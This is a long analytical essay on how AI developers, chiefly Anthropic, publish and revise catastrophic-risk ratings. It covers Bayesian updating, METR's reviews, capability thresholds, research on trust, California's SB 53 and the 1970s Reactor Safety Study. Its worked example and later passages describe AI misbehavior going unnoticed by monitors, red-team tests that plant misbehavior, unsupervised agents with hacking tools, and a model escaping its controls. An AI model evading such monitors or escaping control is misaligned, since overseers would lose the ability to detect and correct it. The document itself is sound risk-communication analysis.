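Anthropic was right to raise the rating under the August report's definition of risk, which is expected catastrophic harm. Expected harm has to allow for a flaw in the safety argument, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula does, so it went up when Anthropic trusted its argument less. The company rated the risk "very low" when it assumed the argument was sound, and "low" once it allowed for the possibility that it wasn't. If it had given a number for each, readers could have seen how much of the risk came from doubt about the argument.

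thezvi agreed that there was enough uncertainty to justify "low", but noticed a second route to the same word. Anthropic's main argument covers misalignment that emerges by accident. It handles deliberate tampering, such as someone secretly training a model to misbehave, under a separate claim, and there it rates the risk "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating had to be at least "low" whatever the company thought about the incidents. If it later resolves all its doubts about them, it still can't consistently return to "very low" without a better argument about tampering.

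Axios quotes Anthropic as saying elsewhere in the August report that it was "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Readers can learn from a statement like this that the evidence has weakened and why, whereas if they see only the change from "very low" to "low", they have to find the explanation elsewhere.

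### One update in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how an incident that harms nobody can raise the estimated risk of a catastrophe. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a developer thinks its monitoring is probably sound but gives a 5% chance that it is leaky, meaning that serious misbehavior would often go unnoticed. It puts the risk of losing control of its models before the next report at 1 in 100,000 if the monitoring is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is leaky. The overall risk is

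0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00006,

or about 1 in 17,000.

The developer then finds several old incidents that its monitors missed. It thinks there was an 80% chance of finding incidents like these if the monitoring is leaky and a 20% chance if it is sound. The discovery is four times as likely if the monitoring is leaky, so the odds that it is leaky rise from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17%.

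Some months later, outside testers plant misbehavior in the developer's systems, and the monitors catch nearly all of it. The developer thinks a result this good had a 60% chance if the monitoring is sound and a 10% chance if it is leaky, so it divides the odds that the monitoring is leaky by six.

| | Chance that monitoring is leaky | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 1 in 17,000 |
| After the missed incidents | 17% | 1 in 5,500 |
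| After the successful test | 3% | 1 in 23,000 |

The incidents tripled the developer's estimate of the overall risk because they changed its view of which kind of monitoring it had. Its estimates of the risk under sound monitoring and under leaky monitoring stayed the same. If it had published a definition of "very low" as below 1 in 10,000, the incidents would have moved its rating to "low", and the test would have moved it back.

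Outsiders could also say exactly where they disagree. A critic might accept every number except the 20%, and think that sound monitoring would have had only a 5% chance of missing so much. The incidents would then be sixteen times as probable under leaky monitoring as under sound monitoring, and the overall risk would rise to about 1 in 2,200. The developer and the critic could settle much of that disagreement by looking at what the monitors should have caught. This would be harder if they had described the risk only in words such as "low".

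The estimate of risk under leaky monitoring is the least certain number, because there are too few observed cases of companies losing control of their models to measure it. Multiplying it by ten would make every overall figure much larger, but it wouldn't change the direction of each update or the list of evidence that could cause the next one.

### When the rating stays the same but the evidence changes

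A company may also need to revise its justification for a rating when the rating itself stays the same. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". In a review published that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this rating, and said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the report alone.

Anthropic's argument drew partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and answer options to be much evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic's framing could have affected the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument focused on models automating research completely and missed the danger that they could greatly speed it up before then.

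Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons that were not in the report. By then, METR had run its own evaluations of the model, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research.

The rating stayed the same between February and May, so someone who tracked only the rating would have missed that the case for it had changed almost completely. This change would matter as soon as one of the new reasons stopped holding. If later models did well in METR's evaluations, for example, the "very low" rating would lose much of its support, and the staff survey could not make up for the loss. A good record would therefore include an entry whenever the evidence behind a rating changes, even if the rating stays the same.

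METR handled its own revision well. Anthropic planned to correct its public report, so METR updated its review to match. METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published both versions of the review, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the original.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic uses a number in one of its judgments about automated research, but the number measures the speed of progress, not the risk. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), AI research crosses a threshold if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires that the company "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, and that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

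Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power together bring a ninefold improvement in a normal year, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also called it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

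In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would produce about a 76-fold improvement in a year, close to 81-fold. But a reader who heard "not yet by a factor of 2" could equally have imagined a factor of 1.5, which would produce a 27-fold improvement. The public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate, but most readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to the threshold.

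In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

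With a range that wide, nobody could be sure whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

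Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

This was a valid way to meet the threshold, since the policy says "observe or expect", and it told readers what kind of evidence the company had relied on. If Anthropic had observed a doubling in models that it already had in July, its public "not yet" in August would have been wrong, but if it only expected a doubling, the statement could have been right in August and out of date by November. METR's view that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July makes the first possibility hard to dismiss.

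An expectation can also turn out to be wrong, so a company that reports one should say when it expects the event to happen. If Anthropic had written that it expected progress to double in speed by a certain month, people could check that month whether it had. They could also ask what the company would do if the doubling never happened.

Mowshowitz describes estimates of the speedup at Anthropic that rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then to about 1.9 as newer and unreleased models entered the data. Although these estimates are uncertain, readers can see roughly how much they rose, which they can't do for the change from "very low" to "low".

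### Thresholds instead of likelihoods

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly state their official conclusions in terms of thresholds. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity if it could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented new routes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them to warn the company before a model reaches those levels. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

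| | Rating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical statement | "The risk is low" | "The model has not reached the Critical level" |
| What it describes | Danger after safeguards | What the model can do |
| How a revision looks | One word replaces another | The model crosses a line |
| What follows from a revision | Often nothing specific | Usually stronger safeguards |
| What the public still doesn't know | The probability | The probability, and how close the model is to the line |

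Thresholds are useful because a company can decide in advance what it will do when it crosses one. Under Anthropic's policy, if a risk report covers models past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, the company must have an outside party review the report. The policy also requires extra analysis in some cases where the industry-wide risk is "high", but it requires nothing comparable for a change from "very low" to "low".

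But a threshold statement isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which also depends on safeguards. A very capable model with excellent safeguards could cross a threshold and pose little danger, less than a weaker model that stays below the threshold but has no safeguards. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold but still posed a low risk is therefore consistent.

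Companies also have to decide what to say when they can't tell from their tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability without definitive evidence that it did. In both cases OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, as Anthropic did in its August rating.

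"We cannot rule it out" could mean a 2% or a 60% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. At 2%, a company might run one more test, while at 60% it should probably assume that the model has crossed it. A developer could keep the threshold and the safeguards it triggers, and also state the probability that the model has reached it.

Thresholds can also change. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research between its February and August reports. thezvi found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable, and argued that a company needs a very good reason to loosen a rule when a model is about to break it. A developer that rewords a threshold should apply both the old and new versions to its current models, whether or not the new one is looser. If the results differ, readers will know that the developer has changed the test.

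### What a revision should record

Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards, some decisions about internal models, and missed safety goals. It doesn't require reports to discuss changes in the ratings, although the company explained the August change anyway. Anthropic also keeps a changelog for the policy and promises to record the differences between versions there. A similar changelog would work for risk estimates.

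An entry for the invented example above, assuming that the developer's models hadn't changed in the meantime, could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and period | The developer loses control of one of its present models before the next report |
| Old estimate | 1 in 17,000, "very low" |
| New estimate | 1 in 5,500, "low" |
| Kind of change | A correction, since the old estimate was also too low |
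| Evidence | A review found incidents that the monitors had missed, which is four times as probable if monitoring is leaky |
| What would lower it | Monitors catch nearly all the misbehavior that outside testers plant (to about 1 in 23,000) |
| What would raise it | The developer finds another set of missed incidents that is just as telling (to about 1 in 2,200) |

A company would be most tempted to leave out the last two rows, because they commit it to a response. They work like warning signs stated in advance, except that they can also lead the company to lower its estimate. If the outside testers successfully hide their planted misbehavior and the company doesn't change its estimate, people can ask why.

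It also helps to say what would lower an estimate again. If a company raises a rating out of general caution, without naming the doubt it wants to resolve, it has no clear point at which to lower the rating. Critics may then see any later reduction as a concession to commercial pressure, and supporters may see the original increase as meaningless. If the company had named a test, both sides would at least be arguing about the result.

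The entry should include any evidence that pointed the other way, as Anthropic did in April when it listed both better alignment and greater capability. Otherwise, over a long series of entries, it would look as if the company had picked a direction first and then found reasons for it. To handle small changes, a developer could update the number whenever its estimate changes by, say, half, and the verbal label only when the number crosses a published boundary. A risk that rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 11,000 would be about ninety times as large but still "very low" if that term covers everything below 1 in 10,000.

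### What changing an estimate does to credibility

A company may worry that the public will trust it less if it keeps changing its mind, or if something it called unlikely happens. In their 2019 experiments, Jenkins, Harris and Lark gave people a prediction that an outcome was unlikely, told them that it had happened, and asked about the person who had made the prediction. People tended to treat the prediction as a mistake, though it need not have been wrong, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The speaker lost the least credibility when the prediction was purely numerical, and it made little difference whether the number was a single figure or a range.

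In a later paper, published in 2021, Jenkins and Harris found that whether a phrase is positive or negative also matters. After an improbable event happened, people thought worse of a speaker who had called it "unlikely" than of one who had said there was "a small chance" of it, which at least pointed toward what happened. This is a reason for an AI developer to write "there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that" a model will escape its controls instead of calling an escape "very unlikely". A quickly contained escape would then do less damage to the credibility of the company's next estimate.

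In 2020, Amanda Burgeno and Susan Joslyn tested how changing a forecast before the outcome affects trust. They had people decide whether to close schools based on successive snowfall forecasts. People trusted the forecasts less when they were inconsistent from one day to the next, but inaccuracy reduced trust more. A forecaster who hides a change to look consistent is therefore likely to lose more trust than they preserve if the old forecast is about to be proved wrong. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk often can't be checked for years, which gives developers a stronger incentive to hide changes. The experiment can't show that the public would reward a company for revising these estimates honestly.

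People also infer a trend from a revision. In 2015, Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen found that when people learn that experts have raised a forecast, they expect them to raise it again. In 2016, Sam Maglio and Evan Polman reported ten studies in which an event with a 30% chance felt closer if the forecast had risen from 20% than if it had fallen from 40%.

When repeated estimates of one event have risen, it is usually a mistake to expect another rise, since a good estimate already includes any rise that the experts expect. But Anthropic's ratings cover a succession of models, each more capable than the last, and a company could reasonably expect next year's models to be riskier than this year's. A reader who saw the rating go from "very low" to "low" and expected it to get worse might be right. The company could tell readers what it expects by publishing a forecast of the next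 report's estimate alongside its estimate for the present models.

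## The speaker's interests, public trust and the law

In September 2026, critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of AI to raise the company's value. Seven weeks later, Anthropic filed to sell shares, and a close reader of the filing accused it of downplaying the same danger. A developer that publishes a risk estimate should expect both accusations, since it may benefit from alarming some audiences and reassuring others.

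### The charge that alarm is marketing

Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, so the warning can also advertise it. It can also prompt governments to write rules that a large company can afford to follow and a small rival can't. Axios reports accusations of both motives and answers that its journalists had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly "spooked" and had seen unreleased models. This is decent evidence that the fear is sincere but weaker evidence that it is justified, because colleagues who talk mostly to each other can share a mistake.

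Some of the warnings also predate the products. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI model to sell, though such statements may later have helped him recruit researchers and donors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon dismissed such fears in the same decade, although their companies also stood to gain from AI. If fear of extinction reliably helped sell AI, they would have had a reason to encourage that fear.

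The charge fits Anthropic better than most companies because Anthropic markets itself partly on its caution. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company presents its share sale as a step toward reducing AI's risks. Investors who saw no danger in AI would have less reason to value a company that promises to reduce it.

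People can check the accusation about favorable rules against the rules themselves. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes an August post in which Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly fits that description, since it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, which doesn't fit the claim that large companies want regulation. Still, a rule can favor large companies without naming them, because building a specialist legal department is harder for a start-up than renting computing power.

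In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport is angry at the company but rejects the commercial explanation. He argues that Hubinger's fear really concerns one narrow kind of system, in which a program repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and carries out the answers. These agents become dangerous when developers give them hacking tools, remove their safeguards and let them run unsupervised for days. Newport thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building them with almost no effect on projected revenue. He guesses that the companies continue because their leaders believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

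If Newport is right, a listener should worry less about greed and more about whether ideology has distorted the estimate. But his claim about revenue is doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to rivals without it. On that reading, stopping would cost Anthropic a great deal of money. Newport's essay also shows that candor can be bad for business, since he endorses a call to boycott both companies' products.

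### The charge that reassurance protects sales

Coxon made the opposite accusation, that executives soften their phrasing for the press and express fear in private. Ma's reporting fits this. Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but more recently called it a multiplier of output. Altman changed his message in a similar way, and both changes came as their companies prepared to sell shares. The timing is suspicious, but both men may have changed their minds for good reasons, and a forecast about jobs is different from one about catastrophe.

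In his August post, Amodei denied that he had been too gloomy and blamed that impression on short clips that leave out what he says about benefits. He thought the public's hostility to AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies and governments, one that had built up over decades. He argued that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only look deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Until then he wanted to be honest about the risks. He expected honesty to harm public trust no more than ignoring the risks would, and possibly less.

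Anthropic's share filing gave both sides new material. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns in it that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and tries to sound like a normal company.

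Both readings are fair, because a risk section is a poor place to look for an estimate. American law requires a company that sells shares to tell investors what could lose them money, and a full list helps protect the company if investors later sue. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to mention every risk but little reason to say how probable each one is. Anthropic, for instance, warns that its models may improve faster than its safeguards, and that this "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents" and hurt its business. That wording would be accurate whether the probability was one in a million or 50%.

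The section also describes harm from the investor's point of view. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A numerical estimate of the risk of loss of control would belong in that document, since a catastrophe could also kill people who own no shares.

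### How much to believe an interested speaker

A speaker's motive to mislead reduces how much a listener should learn from a statement, though it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and an 80% chance that a company would warn the public if it did. How much a warning should change the listener's estimate depends on how likely the company would be to give the same warning if the danger weren't serious.

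| Chance of a warning if the danger is small | Listener's belief in a serious danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% |

A listener who thinks a company would issue the same warning whether the risk was high or low should ignore it, however sincere it sounds. The same is true of a rating of "very low". Stronger language won't make a developer more credible, because a dishonest company can use it just as easily. A developer can gain more credibility by publishing what a dishonest company would avoid, such as a number that its own records could contradict, evidence against its own conclusion, or a critical outside review.

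Listeners can also look for speakers with different interests. Coxon no longer worked for Anthropic when he spoke, and Hinton has no AI company to promote. No marketing department wrote their statements, though neither is free of motives, since a public warning can bring attention.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies may avoid publishing ranges because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that there was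 "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range lowered trust in the number slightly, which could be due to chance, while the verbal caveat lowered it by a full point. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Perhaps a vague caveat leaves readers to imagine how wrong the figure might be, while a range sets limits. Anthropic's "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" is a vague caveat.

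A developer would be wise to give its best estimate as well as the limits of the range. The third experiment used an estimate that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a very wide range of 17,000 to 215,000. Readers' trust did not fall significantly when they saw both the estimate and the range, but it did when they saw only the range. Writing the same information as "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust, though it did not do so significantly in the next experiment.

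The fourth experiment used figures on immigration, a subject that divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. In October 2019, BBC News let the researchers vary a live article about unemployment. Among 1,531 readers who answered a survey, those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less than readers who saw 3.9% alone.

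These experiments support part of Amodei's claim about honesty, but they used official statistics about the present, from civil servants who have no stake in the unemployment figure. An estimate such as "about 1%, and between 0.1% and 10%" covers a hundredfold range, concerns the future and comes from a company with products to sell. The experiments also tested the effect of admitting uncertainty, whereas Amodei was mainly talking about admitting danger. A developer could repeat the experiments with risk estimates published under its own name.

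Grading the evidence may reduce trust more than giving a range does. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection against Covid-19. People told that the evidence was of "low" quality trusted the information a quarter of a standard deviation less than people told nothing about its quality. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) reached a more encouraging conclusion, which is the title of their paper, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

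Some loss of trust is appropriate when the evidence is weak. But a company that labels its evidence "limited" may look worse than a rival that has equally poor evidence and doesn't say so. This is a good argument for requiring every developer to label the strength of its evidence.

### A reassuring summary that its publisher disowned

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took about 60 people three years, estimated the chance of accidents that had never happened. It broke each possible accident into a chain of equipment failures and combined their probabilities. Its public summary put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. A chart showed 100 nuclear plants to be about as dangerous as meteors.

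The commission's press release called the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks". Critics objected, and in 1977 the commission appointed an outside group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The table compares what the public had heard with the group's findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

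| What the public heard in 1975 | What the reviewers found in 1978 |
|---|---|
| The chance of an accident is very small | They could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low |
| The probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way | The true uncertainty was much larger, and they could not say by how much |
| Other accidents are 10,000 times as likely to kill many people | The summary did not show the full consequences of a reactor accident, such as later cancers |
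| The authors carefully considered 1,800 pages of comments | The authors had ignored or evaded some sound criticism |

Lewis and colleagues thought the basic method was sound and wanted the commission to use it more. Most of their complaints were about poor data, bad statistics and failures that can disable several safety systems at once. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not review them properly.

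In January 1979 the commission's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing any endorsement of the summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the critical review to everyone known to have received the study, and not to distribute the study or its summary again without the review. Lewis had told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been presented as part of the report.

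The withdrawal damaged trust more than the reviewers' findings warranted. The reviewers had said only that nobody knew the risk as precisely as the summary implied, not that reactors were dangerous. But *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, told viewers that the government had called some of its own reassurance "unfounded".

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to this one. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, explains in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* how the accident revived the method. He traces the original trouble to the Atomic Energy Commission, which began the study while it was also promoting nuclear power. Some of its officials wanted to prove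 that reactors were safe. The method became more useful once engineers could use it to find weaknesses and no longer had to show that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, a frontier developer assesses a technology that it wants to succeed. It can copy the remedy by including an outside review, criticism and all, in the same file as its risk report. It should also let the reviewers check the summary, since most readers will read no further. The affair doesn't justify replacing numbers with words. The press release also used the words "very low", and the reviewers could show that the factor of five was too small only because the study had stated it.

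### What the law forbids

California's SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but it doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that may be worth $2 trillion, the fine matters much less than the embarrassment. According to the California Assembly, legislators added the good-faith exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

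The ban affects official ratings more than personal estimates. It covers risk from a developer's own models, so an estimate about the whole industry's future systems could easily fall outside it. It also applies to statements by the developer, which may not include an employee's personal opinion. It is harder to say whether a chief executive's remarks on stage count, and the text doesn't settle it. Differing definitions could also cause problems, since a rating of "very low" might be reasonable under Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe but misleading under the much broader one in SB 53.

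New York's RAISE Act has a similar ban, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it lets the European Commission fine them for giving it incorrect or misleading information. The penalty protects the regulator more directly than the public. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies should estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the result in words.

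Staff can help enforce these rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees who report materially false or misleading statements about a large developer's safety framework. It also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report catastrophic risks. If a company published a risk estimate of "very low" while its own experts privately thought otherwise, some of the people who knew could tell the authorities.

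### When a warning becomes evidence

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might one day wipe out humanity. The nonprofits also complain that only the AI industry gets to treat making unsafe products "as inevitable".

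According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits' case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and names five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. When the report was published, the day after the suit was filed, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

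The lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from saying how likely they think a catastrophe is. But silence offers only limited protection. Meta is also a defendant, although Zuckerberg has warned about extinction far less than the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive's private estimate could also come out in court, and it would look worse if the company had been more reassuring in public.

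### Whether the rules favor candor or vagueness

At present they probably favor vagueness, at least in the choice of words.

| What a company publishes | How an opponent could use it |
|---|---|
| "The risk is very low" | The opponent must first establish what the company meant |
| "The risk is below 1 in 10,000" | Higher internal estimates would contradict it |
| "Our chief executive sees a 25% chance of disaster" | It suggests that the company knew of the danger and carried on |
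| No estimate | A large developer must still summarize its risk assessments, but without a number |

In the discussion under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid the subject, especially in interviews and blog posts, where nothing obliges them to speak. Another commenter, tlevin, replied that the law also requires companies to publish reasonably detailed assessments, and that a penalty for false statements is useful once silence isn't an option. The first reader is right about interviews, and tlevin is right about official reports, where the law makes silence difficult. Even in those reports, though, a company can comply using undefined words.

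The good-faith exception makes precise estimates less legally risky than they look. A company that had collected private estimates from its experts, graded the evidence and answered outside criticism could show a court why it thought its number was reasonable. It would have little evidence to offer if it had just written "very low" without asking anyone what the phrase meant. Legislators could also require each summary to include a range, or a word with a published definition. Every developer would then face the same legal risk, so honest ones would no longer be at a disadvantage.

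They could also limit how plaintiffs may use a published estimate. American courts already refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Similar protection for risk estimates would encourage candor. But someone who thinks a 10% chance of extinction is a reason to stop would object to letting a company announce such a risk, continue its work and then keep the announcement out of court. A narrower rule could protect a company from penalties for an honest estimate that proves wrong, while letting courts consider what it did after making the estimate.

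### One official estimate or the spread of staff views

A company could publish one official estimate or the range of opinions among its staff. With an official estimate, someone is responsible for defending and revising it, and the company can use it to decide whether to release a model. But it can hide a sharp disagreement. Ten experts might privately put the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median is 4% and the average is 12%, so the company could honestly publish either figure without revealing that the experts' answers differ by a factor of 500.

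If a company trusts all ten people's estimates equally, the average is usually a better guide to a decision than the median, because it gives weight to the chance that the most worried are right. But one extreme answer can distort the average more easily. A company that publishes a single figure should say which it used.

A staff survey has its own weaknesses. People who fear AI may be more likely to join a company that advertises its caution, or more likely to resign from it. Many employees also know little about alignment. The results would still be more informative than scattered social media posts, especially if the survey were anonymous and included everyone who works on risk. It could test Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Readers could also test Coxon's claim by comparing executives' anonymous answers with what they say in the press.

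A developer should publish an official estimate of the risk from its present models, because it has data about them that nobody else has. It has no special knowledge of what its rivals will build in the next ten years, so for the industry as a whole it should publish the spread of its experts' views. A leader who gives personal odds in an interview could then say where those odds fall in the spread. If Amodei said that his 25% was higher than three-quarters of his colleagues' estimates, listeners would learn much more than they do from the number alone.

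A company that published such figures might lose customers if its rivals did not publish theirs. But Amodei has given his 25% estimate in public without obvious damage to Anthropic's sales, and a page on the company's website would probably attract less attention than he does.

### What outside reviewers can vouch for

Readers who distrust a company may trust someone who has seen its evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. As Mowshowitz understands it, Anthropic is willing to keep embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't.

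If a company could veto reports, readers could infer little from a favorable one about those that were never published, so the lack of a veto makes every published review more credible. A power to delay publication matters less, but it means that a few months of silence are not evidence of good news. Companies should announce each review when it begins, so that readers can notice if the report never appears.

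After Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment, readers could still learn what METR concluded, but they had to trust its judgment on much of the reasoning. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the evidence might help other companies move faster.

SB 53's redaction rules could serve as a useful minimum. A developer that redacts a document required by the law must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Reviewers could add whether the redactions make their conclusion look too mild or too severe, and what they asked to see but didn't get. They should also give their own probability estimate, and the company should have no right to redact it, because a number such as "about 1 in 2,000" reveals no trade secrets.

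Reviewers who need a company's permission for future access have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The nuclear regulator faced a similar problem because it chose and paid the reviewers of its study. It picked people with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, and Lewis wrote that the commissioners never tried to influence them. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever establish with high confidence that meltdowns were very rare, and the group printed his dissent in a footnote to its summary.
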